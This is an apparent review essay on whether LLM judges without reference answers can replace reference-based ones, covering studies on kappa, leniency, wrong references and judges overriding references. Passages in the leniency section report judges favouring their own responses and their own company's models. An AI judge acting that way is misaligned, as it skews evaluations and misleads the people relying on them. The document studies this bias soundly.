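# Whether LLM judges without reference answers can replace judges that have them

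## Judging with and without a reference answer

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade text, usually written by another language model. The grade may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers, and the judge often adds a short explanation. Evaluators adopted the method because chatbots answer in free prose, which a program cannot mark like a multiple-choice test, and because human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and found that GPT-4 matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other.

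The prompt for a reference-based judge contains the task, the answer to be graded, and a reference, which is an answer that evaluators consider correct. A reference-free judge gets only the task and the answer to be graded. References cost money and don't exist for many tasks, so evaluators want to know when a reference-free judge can replace a reference-based one.

### One answer, graded twice

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, asked finance professionals to write hard questions with worked answers. In one question, Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start of the lease and $9,000 at the end of each of the two years, and the task is to work out how the lease affects her 2023 accounts. The experts' answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly, at $10,500 a year, and charges nine months of that, or $7,875, to 2023.

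Suppose a model gets the method right but counts April to December as eight months, and so reports $7,000. The reference-based prompt contains the question, the experts' answer and the model's answer, so the judge can mark the model wrong by comparing two numbers, without doing any accounting. If we remove only the experts' answer, the judge has to redo the calculation, or at least count the months, and it can easily pass a tidy derivation with one slip in it. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) says that a gold answer turns judging into comparison, while a reference-free judge has to supply the standard itself. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) found that judges grade less accurately without a reference on questions about solar-cell research.

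A reference can also make a judge fail an answer that looks good. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that can call software tools. In one item, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica and the model accurately described Kingston. The reference was a call to a search tool with the query "capital of Jamaica". Both judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the reply incorrect with the reference and correct without it. Which verdict is right depends on the purpose of the test. If the test was meant to check whether the assistant looks things up instead of answering from memory, the reference included a requirement that was missing from the prompt without it.

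### Scores, verdicts and rubrics

Pointwise judging takes one answer at a time and returns a score, say from 1 to 10, or a label such as "correct". Pairwise judging takes two answers to the same question and returns the better one, or a tie. Listwise judging ranks several answers at once. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, write all three as a single function that takes an instruction and one or more candidate answers and returns a judgment, with or without an explanation. The instruction contains the original question, the format of the judgment and any extra material, such as a reference answer. An evaluator can therefore remove the reference from any of these formats without changing anything else.

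In pairwise grading, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models (ten models make 45 pairs per question). Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, add that pairwise grading is of limited use when there is only one response to grade or when the evaluator needs a finer scale. According to Zheng and colleagues, pointwise scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the evaluator changes the judge model. The pairwise verdict implied by two pointwise scores may also differ from the one the judge gives when asked to choose. In Yagubyan (2026), *The Coin Flip Judge?*, two judges regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten.

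A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a form in which the judge gives a yes or no on each criterion instead of one overall judgment, and each question can have its own criteria.

The same judge may give a different score when it is run again on the same prompt. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, then draws one at random according to those probabilities. If "7" has a probability of 60% and "8" has 35%, a rerun will often return a different score. When the judge reasons in writing first, one different word early on can also change the reasoning that follows. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Some variation remains even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely piece, because servers handle requests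 in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently from run to run.

Yagubyan measured how often verdicts change when a judge repeats a comparison by asking two small OpenAI models to compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority for that pair, but around a third of the pairs never produced a dissenting verdict, and one reached 56%. The average is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because Yagubyan deliberately paired answers of similar quality and shuffled their order between trials, so some of the changes came from the order rather than from random sampling. Newer models seem much more consistent on a narrower task. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three GPT models and Gemini 3 Flash scored one criterion per call, and repeated calls agreed with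 a kappa between 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

A judge can still rank items consistently when its scores vary between runs. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), the typical spread of five repeated scores grew from 0.07 to 1.01 as the temperature rose from 0 to 1, but the correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended ranking stayed near 0.88. The ranking was fairly easy, though, because the 30 test items came from three widely separated levels.

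### What counts as a reference

Evaluators give judges several kinds of material, and papers differ on which kinds they call references. The definition above settles most cases because it requires a reference to be an answer to the question.

| In the prompt | Example | Reference? |
|---|---|---|
| The single correct answer | $7,875, with the working | Yes |
| One acceptable answer among many | A good essay on the set topic | Yes, though a very different essay may be as good |
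| A source text that the answer must respect | The article behind a summary, or the data behind a chart | No |
| A rubric | "Spreads the cost evenly over the lease" | No, unless a criterion gives the answer away |

Some reference answers are only examples of an acceptable answer, which is a looser standard than a correct one. *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) tells the judge in its grading prompt that the reference "may not be the only possible one" and presents it as an example of an answer worth four out of five. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses strong sample answers in a similar way, for tasks with no single solution. A rubric becomes more like a reference answer as its criteria get more specific. A judge given the criterion "States an expense of $7,875" is a reference-based judge, because the criterion is the reference answer in another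 format. Some judges get both a rubric and a reference answer, as in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), where the judge uses them to score a student's solution.

Source texts cause the most confusion about what counts as a reference. In *Lexara-RF*, Palani and Setlur (2026) grade charts that a model draws in reply to a user's question. They call their method reference-free, but it has access to the underlying data and reruns the chart's calculations on them. Chen, Dong and colleagues would count such evidence as a reference. Whichever label is used, a judge with the data has a standard outside its own knowledge, so its good results are little evidence that a judge with only the question would do well. For the same reason, Chen, Wei and colleagues limit their theory of reference-free judging to cases with no rubric and no outside evidence.

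Krumdick and colleagues also tested judges that first wrote their own answer and then graded against it. These judges are still reference-free, because nobody has verified those answers and they contain nothing that the judges could not already produce.

### Why evaluators drop references

Krumdick and colleagues' professionals spent about an hour writing, cleaning and verifying each question and its answer in the finance set. The 160 questions therefore took roughly a month of full-time expert work, not counting the grading of responses.

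Spending more money does not solve the problem for open-ended tasks. A request for "revenue by category" has several good charts as answers, and Palani and Setlur argue that no list of references can cover them all, so a judge that relies on the list will reject good work. A company monitoring a live product also has no reference when an answer goes out, because its users keep asking new things. For creative writing, Chen, Dong and colleagues ran their judges with and without rubrics but left out the reference-based settings.

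Some questions have no reference answer because nobody has answered them. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) collects 500 unsolved questions from the Stack Exchange websites to test language models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems, and the company writes that the correctness of these attempts is hard to establish without expert review. By October 2026 OpenAI had given a model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In mathematics, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks formal proofs line by line, can do some of the reviewing, but no such program exists for questions about history or retrocomputing.

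### The usual check

Some notation helps here. For any answer, let F be the score from the reference-free judge, B the score from the reference-based judge, and T the true quality of the answer on the same scale. An evaluator who wants to do without references typically proceeds like this:

1. Take a subset of questions that do have references, and have the judge score the same answers both ways, which gives an F and a B for each.
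2. Compute the correlation between F and B, a number that is high when the two sets of scores rise and fall together.
3. If it is high enough, use F alone on everything else.

B is the standard in this procedure. Social scientists call this reasoning convergent validity, in which people trust a new measure because it correlates with one they already trust. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, note that early studies justified LLM judges this way, with human ratings as the standard, and object that the ratings were often unsound. The same objection applies to B. Evaluators care about the error F − T, which is the sum of F − B and B − T, but the check measures only F − B.

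T is rarely available for comparison. It is clear for the lease question, but the experts who graded model responses for Krumdick and colleagues reached no usable consensus on 14% of the material, even though the questions were designed to be unambiguous.

Palani and Setlur tested whether F tracked human ratings of 120 responses as well as B did. They detected no difference on 11 of 13 measures, but they estimated that they would have needed about 400 responses to detect a small one. They also examined 36 responses where F and B were far apart. Only 24% of these cases were true errors. In the rest, the response was a valid alternative to the reference or disclosed the same thing in different words. A gap between F and B therefore doesn't always mean that F is wrong.

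Generalizing from the subset to the other questions is the weakest part of the procedure, because questions that have references are by definition ones somebody could answer. Nie and colleagues faced an extreme case of this problem, since they wanted to judge answers to unsolved questions. They tuned their judges on a difficult exam with known answers, confirmed on 30 further questions that the judges' accuracy carried over, and then applied them to the unsolved ones. People later checked 91 of the answers that had passed and accepted 10. On the exam, 40% of the answers passed by the best judging method were correct. Nie and colleagues meant the judges only to weed out bad answers before human review. Correct answers are also presumably rarer among unsolved questions, which would lower the share of passed answers that are correct even if the judges worked equally well.

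### What "stand in for" can mean

Say that two models, P and Q, each answer two questions, and that 6 is the pass mark.

| Answer | B | F |
|---|---|---|
| P, question 1 | 9 | 8 |
| P, question 2 | 5 | 9 |
| Q, question 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Q, question 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Average for P | 7 | 8.5 |
| Average for Q | 4 | 6.5 |

If the evaluator only wants to rank the models, F is enough, because both B and F rank P above Q. But F ranks the four answers differently from B, placing P's second answer first instead of third. Within each question, F still scores the right answer higher, which would be enough for someone choosing between P and Q one question at a time. F's absolute scores are also wrong by two points on average, and it passes all four answers, while B passes only two.

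Less obviously, a judge can put every answer in the right order and still put the models in the wrong order. Suppose B is 10 and 1 for P's answers and 5 and 5 for Q's, while F is 7 and 1 for P's and 6 and 6 for Q's. The order of the answers is the same under both, but P's average is higher than Q's under B (5.5 to 5) and lower under F (4 to 6). Of the four kinds of substitution, only equal scores on every answer guarantee the other three.

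Laskar and colleagues found that three models ranked in broadly the same order with and without references, but the reference-free scores were consistently higher, and for two of the models the difference was too large to be explained by chance. Someone could therefore have used the reference-free scores to choose a model, but not to report how often it gets its tool calls right. Reference-free rankings can also depend on the judge. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six different reference-free judges, four of the five came first under at least one judge.

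## What a judge loses when the reference is taken away

A judge without a reference answer has to supply its own standard, so its verdict depends on what the model learned in training and what it can work out while judging. Chen and colleagues call this "implicit re-solving", because a judge that can't answer a question has no independent way to check someone else's answer.

They turn the idea into a probability model for questions with one correct answer. Say that the judge solves the question with probability c, that there are k possible answers, and that a judge that gets it wrong is equally likely to land on any of the k − 1 wrong answers. In the simplest version, the judge passes an answer only if it matches its own. It then passes a correct answer with probability c and a wrong one with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). The difference between the two is

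c − (1 − c)/(k − 1) = (kc − 1)/(k − 1).

On four-option questions, a judge that can solve 70% of them passes 70% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. If it solves only 25%, the rate expected from guessing, it passes 25% of both, so its verdicts don't help separate correct answers from wrong ones. Adding a reference is roughly equivalent to raising the share of questions the judge can solve to 100%.

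This simple version assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the answer. But two language models may well make the same mistake, and then the judge passes the wrong answer because it agrees with it. The simple version also predicts that a judge of free-text answers, where k is enormous, will almost never pass a wrong answer and will err only by rejecting correct ones. Most experiments have found the opposite. Judges probably often look for errors in the answer without solving the question themselves.

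### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues knew which questions each judge model had answered correctly, so they could test the link between answering a question and judging other responses to it. To their 160 finance questions they added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Each response received three human grades under a strict rule that one wrong step fails the whole response, and 1,036 responses had a clear enough verdict to use. Five of the six models then served as judges; the sixth, Gemma 2 2B, couldn't keep to the output format. Each judge graded every response five times, and the majority verdict was used. All five judges date from 2024 and are far weaker than current models.

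Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. Let p_o be the share of responses on which judge and experts agree, and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them passes a response. Then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose experts pass 80 of 100 responses, the judge passes 90, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of responses by chance, so kappa is only 0.06/0.26, or 0.23. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the experts 80% of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

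The table gives kappa for judges that graded one response at a time with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself ("own"), and with the human-written reference.

| Judge | Could answer: none | Own | Human | Could not answer: none | Own | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
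| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without the human reference, every judge lost some agreement on questions it could answer and nearly all agreement on questions it could not. GPT-4o's agreement on the latter was 0.16, with a margin of error of 0.14, so it is barely distinguishable from chance. These questions are presumably harder, but the human reference restored agreement on them, so the responses could be graded and the judges mainly lacked the answer.

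GPT-4o with a reference had a higher kappa on the questions it couldn't answer (0.81) than on those it could (0.59). This is probably a side effect of kappa, which tends to be lower when most responses deserve the same verdict. Krumdick and colleagues also report F1, which combines the share of passed responses that were correct with the share of correct responses that passed. With a reference, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.86 on questions it could answer and 0.84 on the others. Without a reference, it was 0.83 and 0.34.

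A weaker judge with a reference also did better than a stronger judge without one. Over all questions, the small Qwen model reached a kappa of 0.63 when given the experts' answers, while GPT-4o reached 0.47 without them. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had similarly found that models that answered a question wrongly could still grade it accurately once they had the reference.

The results with human references make the judges look somewhat better than they are. The human graders saw the same references and were told to treat them as correct, so some of the agreement comes from sharing them. Another experiment by Krumdick and colleagues suggests that this isn't the main reason for the agreement. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, they replaced the human references with its answers. Kappa across the five judges was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human references and 0.46 for none,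 so GPT-4o's answers gave about two-thirds of the benefit. References from unrelated questions gave 0.50, no clear improvement on having none, so the gain doesn't come from the different prompt format either.

The GPT-4o answers used as references in that experiment had passed a human check, so the result doesn't show that judges can write their own references. In pairwise grading, where each pair contained one correct and one incorrect response, writing its own reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. The grading prompt stated that the reference was always correct, so a judge that had got the question wrong was told to trust its own mistake. The effect was less consistent when judges graded single responses. Llama and Qwen gained about 0.1 on questions they couldn't answer, but the margins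 of error are about as large as the gains.

### Harder tasks and stronger judges

In *Graders Should Cheat*, Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) gave judges "privileged information" that the answering models did not have. One of their tests used Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images. Judges chose between two models' responses, and the researchers compared those choices with the average of about five human ratings. They used Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the items in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

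| Material in the judge's prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question and responses only | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Rating guidelines | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Image caption | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Caption and guidelines | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Reference answer | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The reference improved the judges' agreement with human ratings much more than the other two kinds of material combined. With all three, both judges matched the average human rating better than a single human rater did (0.55). But the human raters also had the references, so this comparison has the same flaw as Krumdick and colleagues' experiment.

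The benefit was larger on harder questions. On the difficult part of Vibe-Eval, privileged information tripled Gemini 1.5 Pro's correlation. On olympiad mathematics, full solutions raised five judges' correlation with expert graders by 0.18 to 0.37. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the most, rising from about 0.34 to 0.71. A simple program that only checked final answers reached 0.60, far above Sonnet's result without the solutions.

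These judges are also from 2024, and newer models can answer much more. But *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* tests Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, and the loss was still large. The 755 questions ask for values such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of solar cell, and a program computed the answers from 45,441 device records. Six systems, all built on the same small model, answered each question. Claude's kappa was 0.982 with the computed answer in the prompt and 0.557 without it.

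Without a reference, Claude gave the right verdict on 84.9% of the answers. However, only about a fifth of the answers were correct, so a judge that marked every answer wrong would have scored 79.6%. The 0.982 mainly shows that Claude can compare numbers reliably, because a judge with the answer and the permitted tolerance does almost the same job as the program that determined which answers were correct.

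Giving Claude up to eight passages that the answering system had retrieved from the literature hardly helped (0.576), presumably because eight passages can't confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. The type of question mattered more. On comparisons between materials and on trends over time, Claude's kappa was at most 0.09 without a reference, no better than chance, and about 0.9 with one.

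Smaller judges' scores fell sharply without reference answers, from 0.673 to 0.087 for Qwen3-14B and from 0.621 to 0.112 for Qwen3-8B. Both gave first place to a system that answered without access to the literature and was right only 4.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B accepted 91% of that system's wrong answers as correct.

### Leniency and strictness

Most judges become more lenient without a reference. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026) first tested judges' knowledge of a task, then varied whether and where the reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference tended to accept incorrect answers. Adding the reference changed up to 85% of verdicts, though presumably fewer in most settings. On a sample with human labels, the changes generally brought verdicts closer to the human ones.

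In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), twelve judges rated responses to 5,000 prompts, and their ratings similarly clustered near the top of the scale. The paper's explanation is that most responses look good in isolation. This seems plausible, since language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, and a judge that only looks for visible flaws will find few.

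The higher reference-free scores in the tool-calling experiment by Laskar and colleagues show how large the shift can be with more recent judges. The table gives the share of responses that passed, averaged over GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Model under test | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 69.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 80.4% | 85.1% |

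Laskar and colleagues checked the shift with McNemar's test, which compares two verdicts on the same item and uses only the responses whose verdict changed. If the reference made no systematic difference, about as many verdicts would change from pass to fail as from fail to pass. If 50 verdicts changed and 40 of them went the same way, chance would be a very poor explanation. The test gave p < 0.001 with both judges for GPT-Realtime-1.5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live. They don't report a result for Qwen3-Omni, although its scores rose by about six points.

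Some of the extra passes were reasonable, as with the question about Jamaica's capital. In another conversation, a user asked for a hotel in Portland, and the model asked about dates and preferences before searching. The reference was an immediate search, so the judges failed the response when they had it. Without the reference, Gemini passed the response and GPT-5 still failed it, and the human annotators preferred Gemini's verdict.

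On the solar-cell questions, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 30.7% of correct answers and passed 11.1% of wrong ones when it had no reference. This is closer to what Chen and colleagues' model predicts for a judge that can't solve the question. Claude passed between 6% and 11% of wrong answers from systems that retrieved text, but 46.6% of those from a system that could query the database of device records, probably because such answers look precise and contain little that a reader could object to. When the prompt included the queries and their results, Claude caught some mistakes, such as computing a mean where the question asked for a median, and passed 26.0% of that system's wrong answers. With the reference, it passed 0.8%.

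The average score can hide all this. In the condition with the queries, Claude put the database system's accuracy at 52.2%, almost exactly the true 52.6%, because it happened to pass about as many wrong answers as it failed correct ones.

Judges seem to be especially lenient toward themselves. This is a natural result of re-solving, since a model that makes a mistake when answering is likely to make it again when judging. Such leniency is harder to correct than equal leniency toward every model, which the evaluator could fix by subtracting a constant. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges were on average more likely to pass incorrect responses when the responses were their own. The gap was particularly large when judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and a human reference reduced it.

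Laskar and colleagues' figures suggest that judges can also favour models from their own company. With the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live 3.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. Without it, the gap grew to 8.1 points, while the judges' scores for each of the other two models differed by no more than about half a point. As a result, without the reference, GPT-5 ranked Qwen3-Omni first and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked Google's model first.

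Zhou and colleagues, however, concluded that privileged information does little against self-preference. Of a judge's errors, 43.3% favoured its own response without the privileged information and 45.5% with it. But the judge made fewer errors with the information, so the number of self-favouring errors probably fell. These shares are also about what one would expect from a judge with no self-preference, since one of the two responses in each pair came from the judge's own model. *Reference-Guided Verdict*, which gave every judge a reference, found no significant self-preference.

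### The question in the prompt

Some of what looks like missing knowledge may come from a vague instruction. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied explanations that language models wrote for people whose requests a rule system had denied. In one case, a family applying for public housing had assets above the limit and owned a home fit to live in, either of which was enough for a denial. A model correctly explained that the assets were too high, but if the family reduced them and reapplied, it would be denied again because of the home.

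An explanation is useful in this sense if changing the facts in it could reverse the decision, which a program can determine exactly from the rules. Three recent judges received the case, the applicant's goal and an explanation, and each rated 2,800 explanations from 1 to 5. Arunkumar V measured how well the ratings separated useful explanations from useless ones by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen useful explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen useless one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

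| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for correct reasons | AUROC: are the reasons correct? | AUROC: would acting on it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 |

The judges' high ratings for correctness were partly deserved, since most of the explanations gave a true reason, and an explanation can be correct without being useful. But the judges rated nearly everything highly, and their ratings barely distinguished true reasons from false ones, with an AUROC between 0.54 and 0.56.

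The question about acting on the explanation worked far better for two of the three judges. It probably helps that the judge has something specific to work out, which is what happens to the application if the named facts change. GPT-6 Luna still reached 0.97 when this was the only question in the prompt, so the result doesn't depend on answering several questions at once. But its ratings of overall quality became less accurate (0.89, down from 0.94) when they no longer followed the question about acting on the explanation.

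A better question can therefore recover much of what a judge loses without a reference, at least where a capable model can derive the answer from the case. But an evaluator could not have predicted from the wording that the question would fail with Qwen3.8-27B. Arunkumar V could only discover the failure by comparing the ratings with the program's exact answers, so choosing the judge still required some ground truth.

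### Where the reference adds little

The loss can be small on questions that the judge can answer. On these questions, removing the human reference lowered the F1 scores of Krumdick and colleagues' judges by at most three points, and Phi-4's didn't change. Kappa fell more, by 0.12 to 0.23, because it counts the wrong responses that a judge correctly fails, and F1 doesn't. An evaluator who wants to catch the occasional bad answer would therefore notice the missing reference much more than one who mainly wants good answers to pass.

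Some tasks are also easier to check than to solve. A judge that can't solve an equation may still be able to plug in a proposed solution and see whether both sides match. Chen and colleagues' model doesn't describe this kind of judging, because the judge in their model compares the answer with one of its own.

Training a model specifically to judge may also reduce the loss. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes judges trained for six languages. The best one had a kappa between 0.69 and 0.75 with references and between 0.63 and 0.68 without, a much smaller loss than GPT-4o's drop from 0.81 to 0.16. Giving the judge a reference in the language of the task was about as harmful, lowering the range to between 0.59 and 0.73.

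When the aim is to predict which response people prefer, there may be no correct answer to give the judge. Zhou and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 Pro on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses. It picked the preferred response 88.1% of the time with no help and 94.4% with rating guidelines, close to the best specially trained models. For the chat and safety questions, though, the guidelines came from a model that had seen 20 rated responses from each group of questions. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect patterns specific to RewardBench, and new tasks might benefit less.

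*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) compares a task with a single correct answer to one with many. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect items, so guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs from the single-answer task, a judge scored 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with the reference. Most of the loss could therefore be recovered without a reference if someone supplied the knowledge. Part of the reference's remaining advantage arises because a correct answer repeats the reference, so the judge can hardly misjudge it.

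The reference was much less useful for 310 summaries, where many different texts would be acceptable. A judge with only a reference summary seemed to flag more correct sentences as errors than a judge without one, perhaps because the reference didn't mention the same things. The evidence for this is weak, since the increase was not statistically significant under one scoring method (p = 0.133) and only just significant under a stricter one (p = 0.047).

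## Whether the reference-based judge is a sound yardstick

The usual check measures the gap between the reference-free score F and the reference-based score B, and assumes that B is close to the true quality T. This is often reasonable for short answers, because LLM judges are good at comparing an answer with a reference, as Claude Opus 5.5 was on the solar-cell questions. Simple programs seem much worse at it. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) cites a rule-based program that was right on only 67% of the easier items in VerifyBench, a set of reasoning questions, mainly because it rejected correct answers written in a different algebraic form. Even a perfect comparison can give the wrong score if the reference is flawed, and some judges don't follow the reference.

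### Wrong references

GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed all 40 and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. They corrected these before running their own tests.

They also measured how much a wrong reference harms judging. People edited the human-written references to change the final answer but keep the style. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, kappa across the five judges fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference. The judges marked many correct responses wrong because they didn't match the edited references.

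A judge that followed a mistaken reference exactly would fail every response that didn't contain the same mistake. Its kappa would be about zero, like that of a judge that passes everything. The remaining kappa of 0.21 therefore comes from judges that didn't follow the reference. In most of these cases the judge wrongly stated that the response and the reference agreed, but sometimes it identified the mistake and overruled the reference.

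Wrong references matter more as the tested models improve. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to audit six benchmarks. In the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, they looked at the 98 questions on which the grader had failed every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. The question or its reference was defective in 86 cases, the grader had rejected a correct answer in 4, and the model was actually wrong in only 8. Some defects were ambiguities. For example, a question from another of the benchmarks asked for an energy without specifying a convention that changes the result by a factor of four.

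The physicists found defects in 86 of the 98 questions they audited, partly because they only looked at questions that a strong model had failed. But at least 43% of all 202 questions in the set are defective, and the share could be higher because nobody audited the rest. With the 86 defective questions removed, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%.

Wrong references penalize strong models most. Suppose that 10% of the references are wrong, that the judge compares answers with references perfectly, and that no answer happens to match a wrong reference. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly is then marked wrong on 46% of them, and about 13% of those marks are undeserved. A model that answers 98% correctly is marked wrong on 11.8%, and about 83% of those marks are undeserved. A reference-free judge that can solve the questions would pass these correct answers, but checking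 it against the reference-based judge would count each of those verdicts as an error.

A reference-based judge can also be badly wrong and still correlate well with human marks. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. The models marked each answer with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a deliberately corrupted one, for instance with a flipped sign or a result shifted by a factor of ten. The table compares the average of the five models' marks with human marks.

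| Solution in the prompt | Average error, as a share of the available marks | Spearman correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.849 |
| Correct | 0.083 | 0.885 |
| False | 0.316 | 0.772 |

When the judges were given false solutions as references, their marks were off by almost a third of the marks available, and some correct answers got almost no marks. The judges still ranked the answers much as humans did, probably because wrong answers scored low anyway and the models still recognised many of the correct ones. Averaging the models' marks also helped, raising the correlation with human marks to 0.77, compared with 0.59 to 0.74 for individual models. An evaluator who saw only the 0.77 might well accept these judges as a yardstick, although every reference they used was wrong.

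### Judges that ignore the reference

A judge may also ignore a reference that contradicts what it learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* with 13 judges and four collections of factual questions. For each question, they created a wrong reference to substitute for the correct one and generated two one-sentence answers, one matching each reference. This gives four pairings of reference and answer. The judge should pass an answer that matches the reference in the prompt and fail one that doesn't, even when the reference is wrong.

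In one item, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*, and the reference answer is Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. A response naming Bing Russell should pass under the rule, but the judge, GPT-4o, reasoned that the correct answer was Shere Khan and failed the response.

This was a random swap, in which the new reference is another answer of the same type (here, a person) from the same collection. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a believable wrong answer. The drops in accuracy were largest on SciQ, a set of science questions:

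| Judge | Drop after a random swap (points) | Drop after a plausible swap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen 3 30B, reasoning version | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

After random swaps of the reference answers, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge on SciQ was 49.8%, no better than guessing. It still marked most answers that contradicted the new reference wrong, but it marked only 14% of those that matched the new reference correct. On the other three datasets, it marked between 27% and 43% of the matching answers correct.

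Better prompts helped only a little. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely solely on the reference, its drop on SciQ shrank from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop after random swaps to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it a chance to recall the true answer.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less vulnerable. That holds within some older model families, but GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any collection. Reasoning before the verdict may partly explain GPT-5's result, though Qwen 3 4B, a small reasoning model, still lost 40 points on SciQ.

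A judge that ignores a wrong reference often reaches the right verdict. The check is less reliable when the judge ignores a right reference in favor of its own wrong belief, because B then repeats F's mistake and the correlation between them rises. One of Lee and colleagues' tests suggests that this is less common than the large drops imply. The test used questions that a judge had answered wrongly, with the judge's own wrong answer as the swapped reference. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference, so the judges apparently followed the true reference even though it contradicted their own answer. The drops were also smaller for facts that change quickly, where a judge's knowledge is most likely to be out of date.

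The physics judges deferred to false solutions while GPT-4o often refused to, probably because the mistakes differed in how easy they were to see. It takes no calculation to know that Bing Russell isn't Mowgli's enemy, but a flipped sign can go unnoticed until someone redoes the derivation. The smaller drops after plausible swaps fit this explanation. Most real mistakes in references are hard to see, so judges will tend to follow them.

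### Correct answers that the reference leaves out

A reference can be true but incomplete. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026) describes a question about a recording that mentioned two properties. The reference listed only one, so the judge failed every answer that named both.

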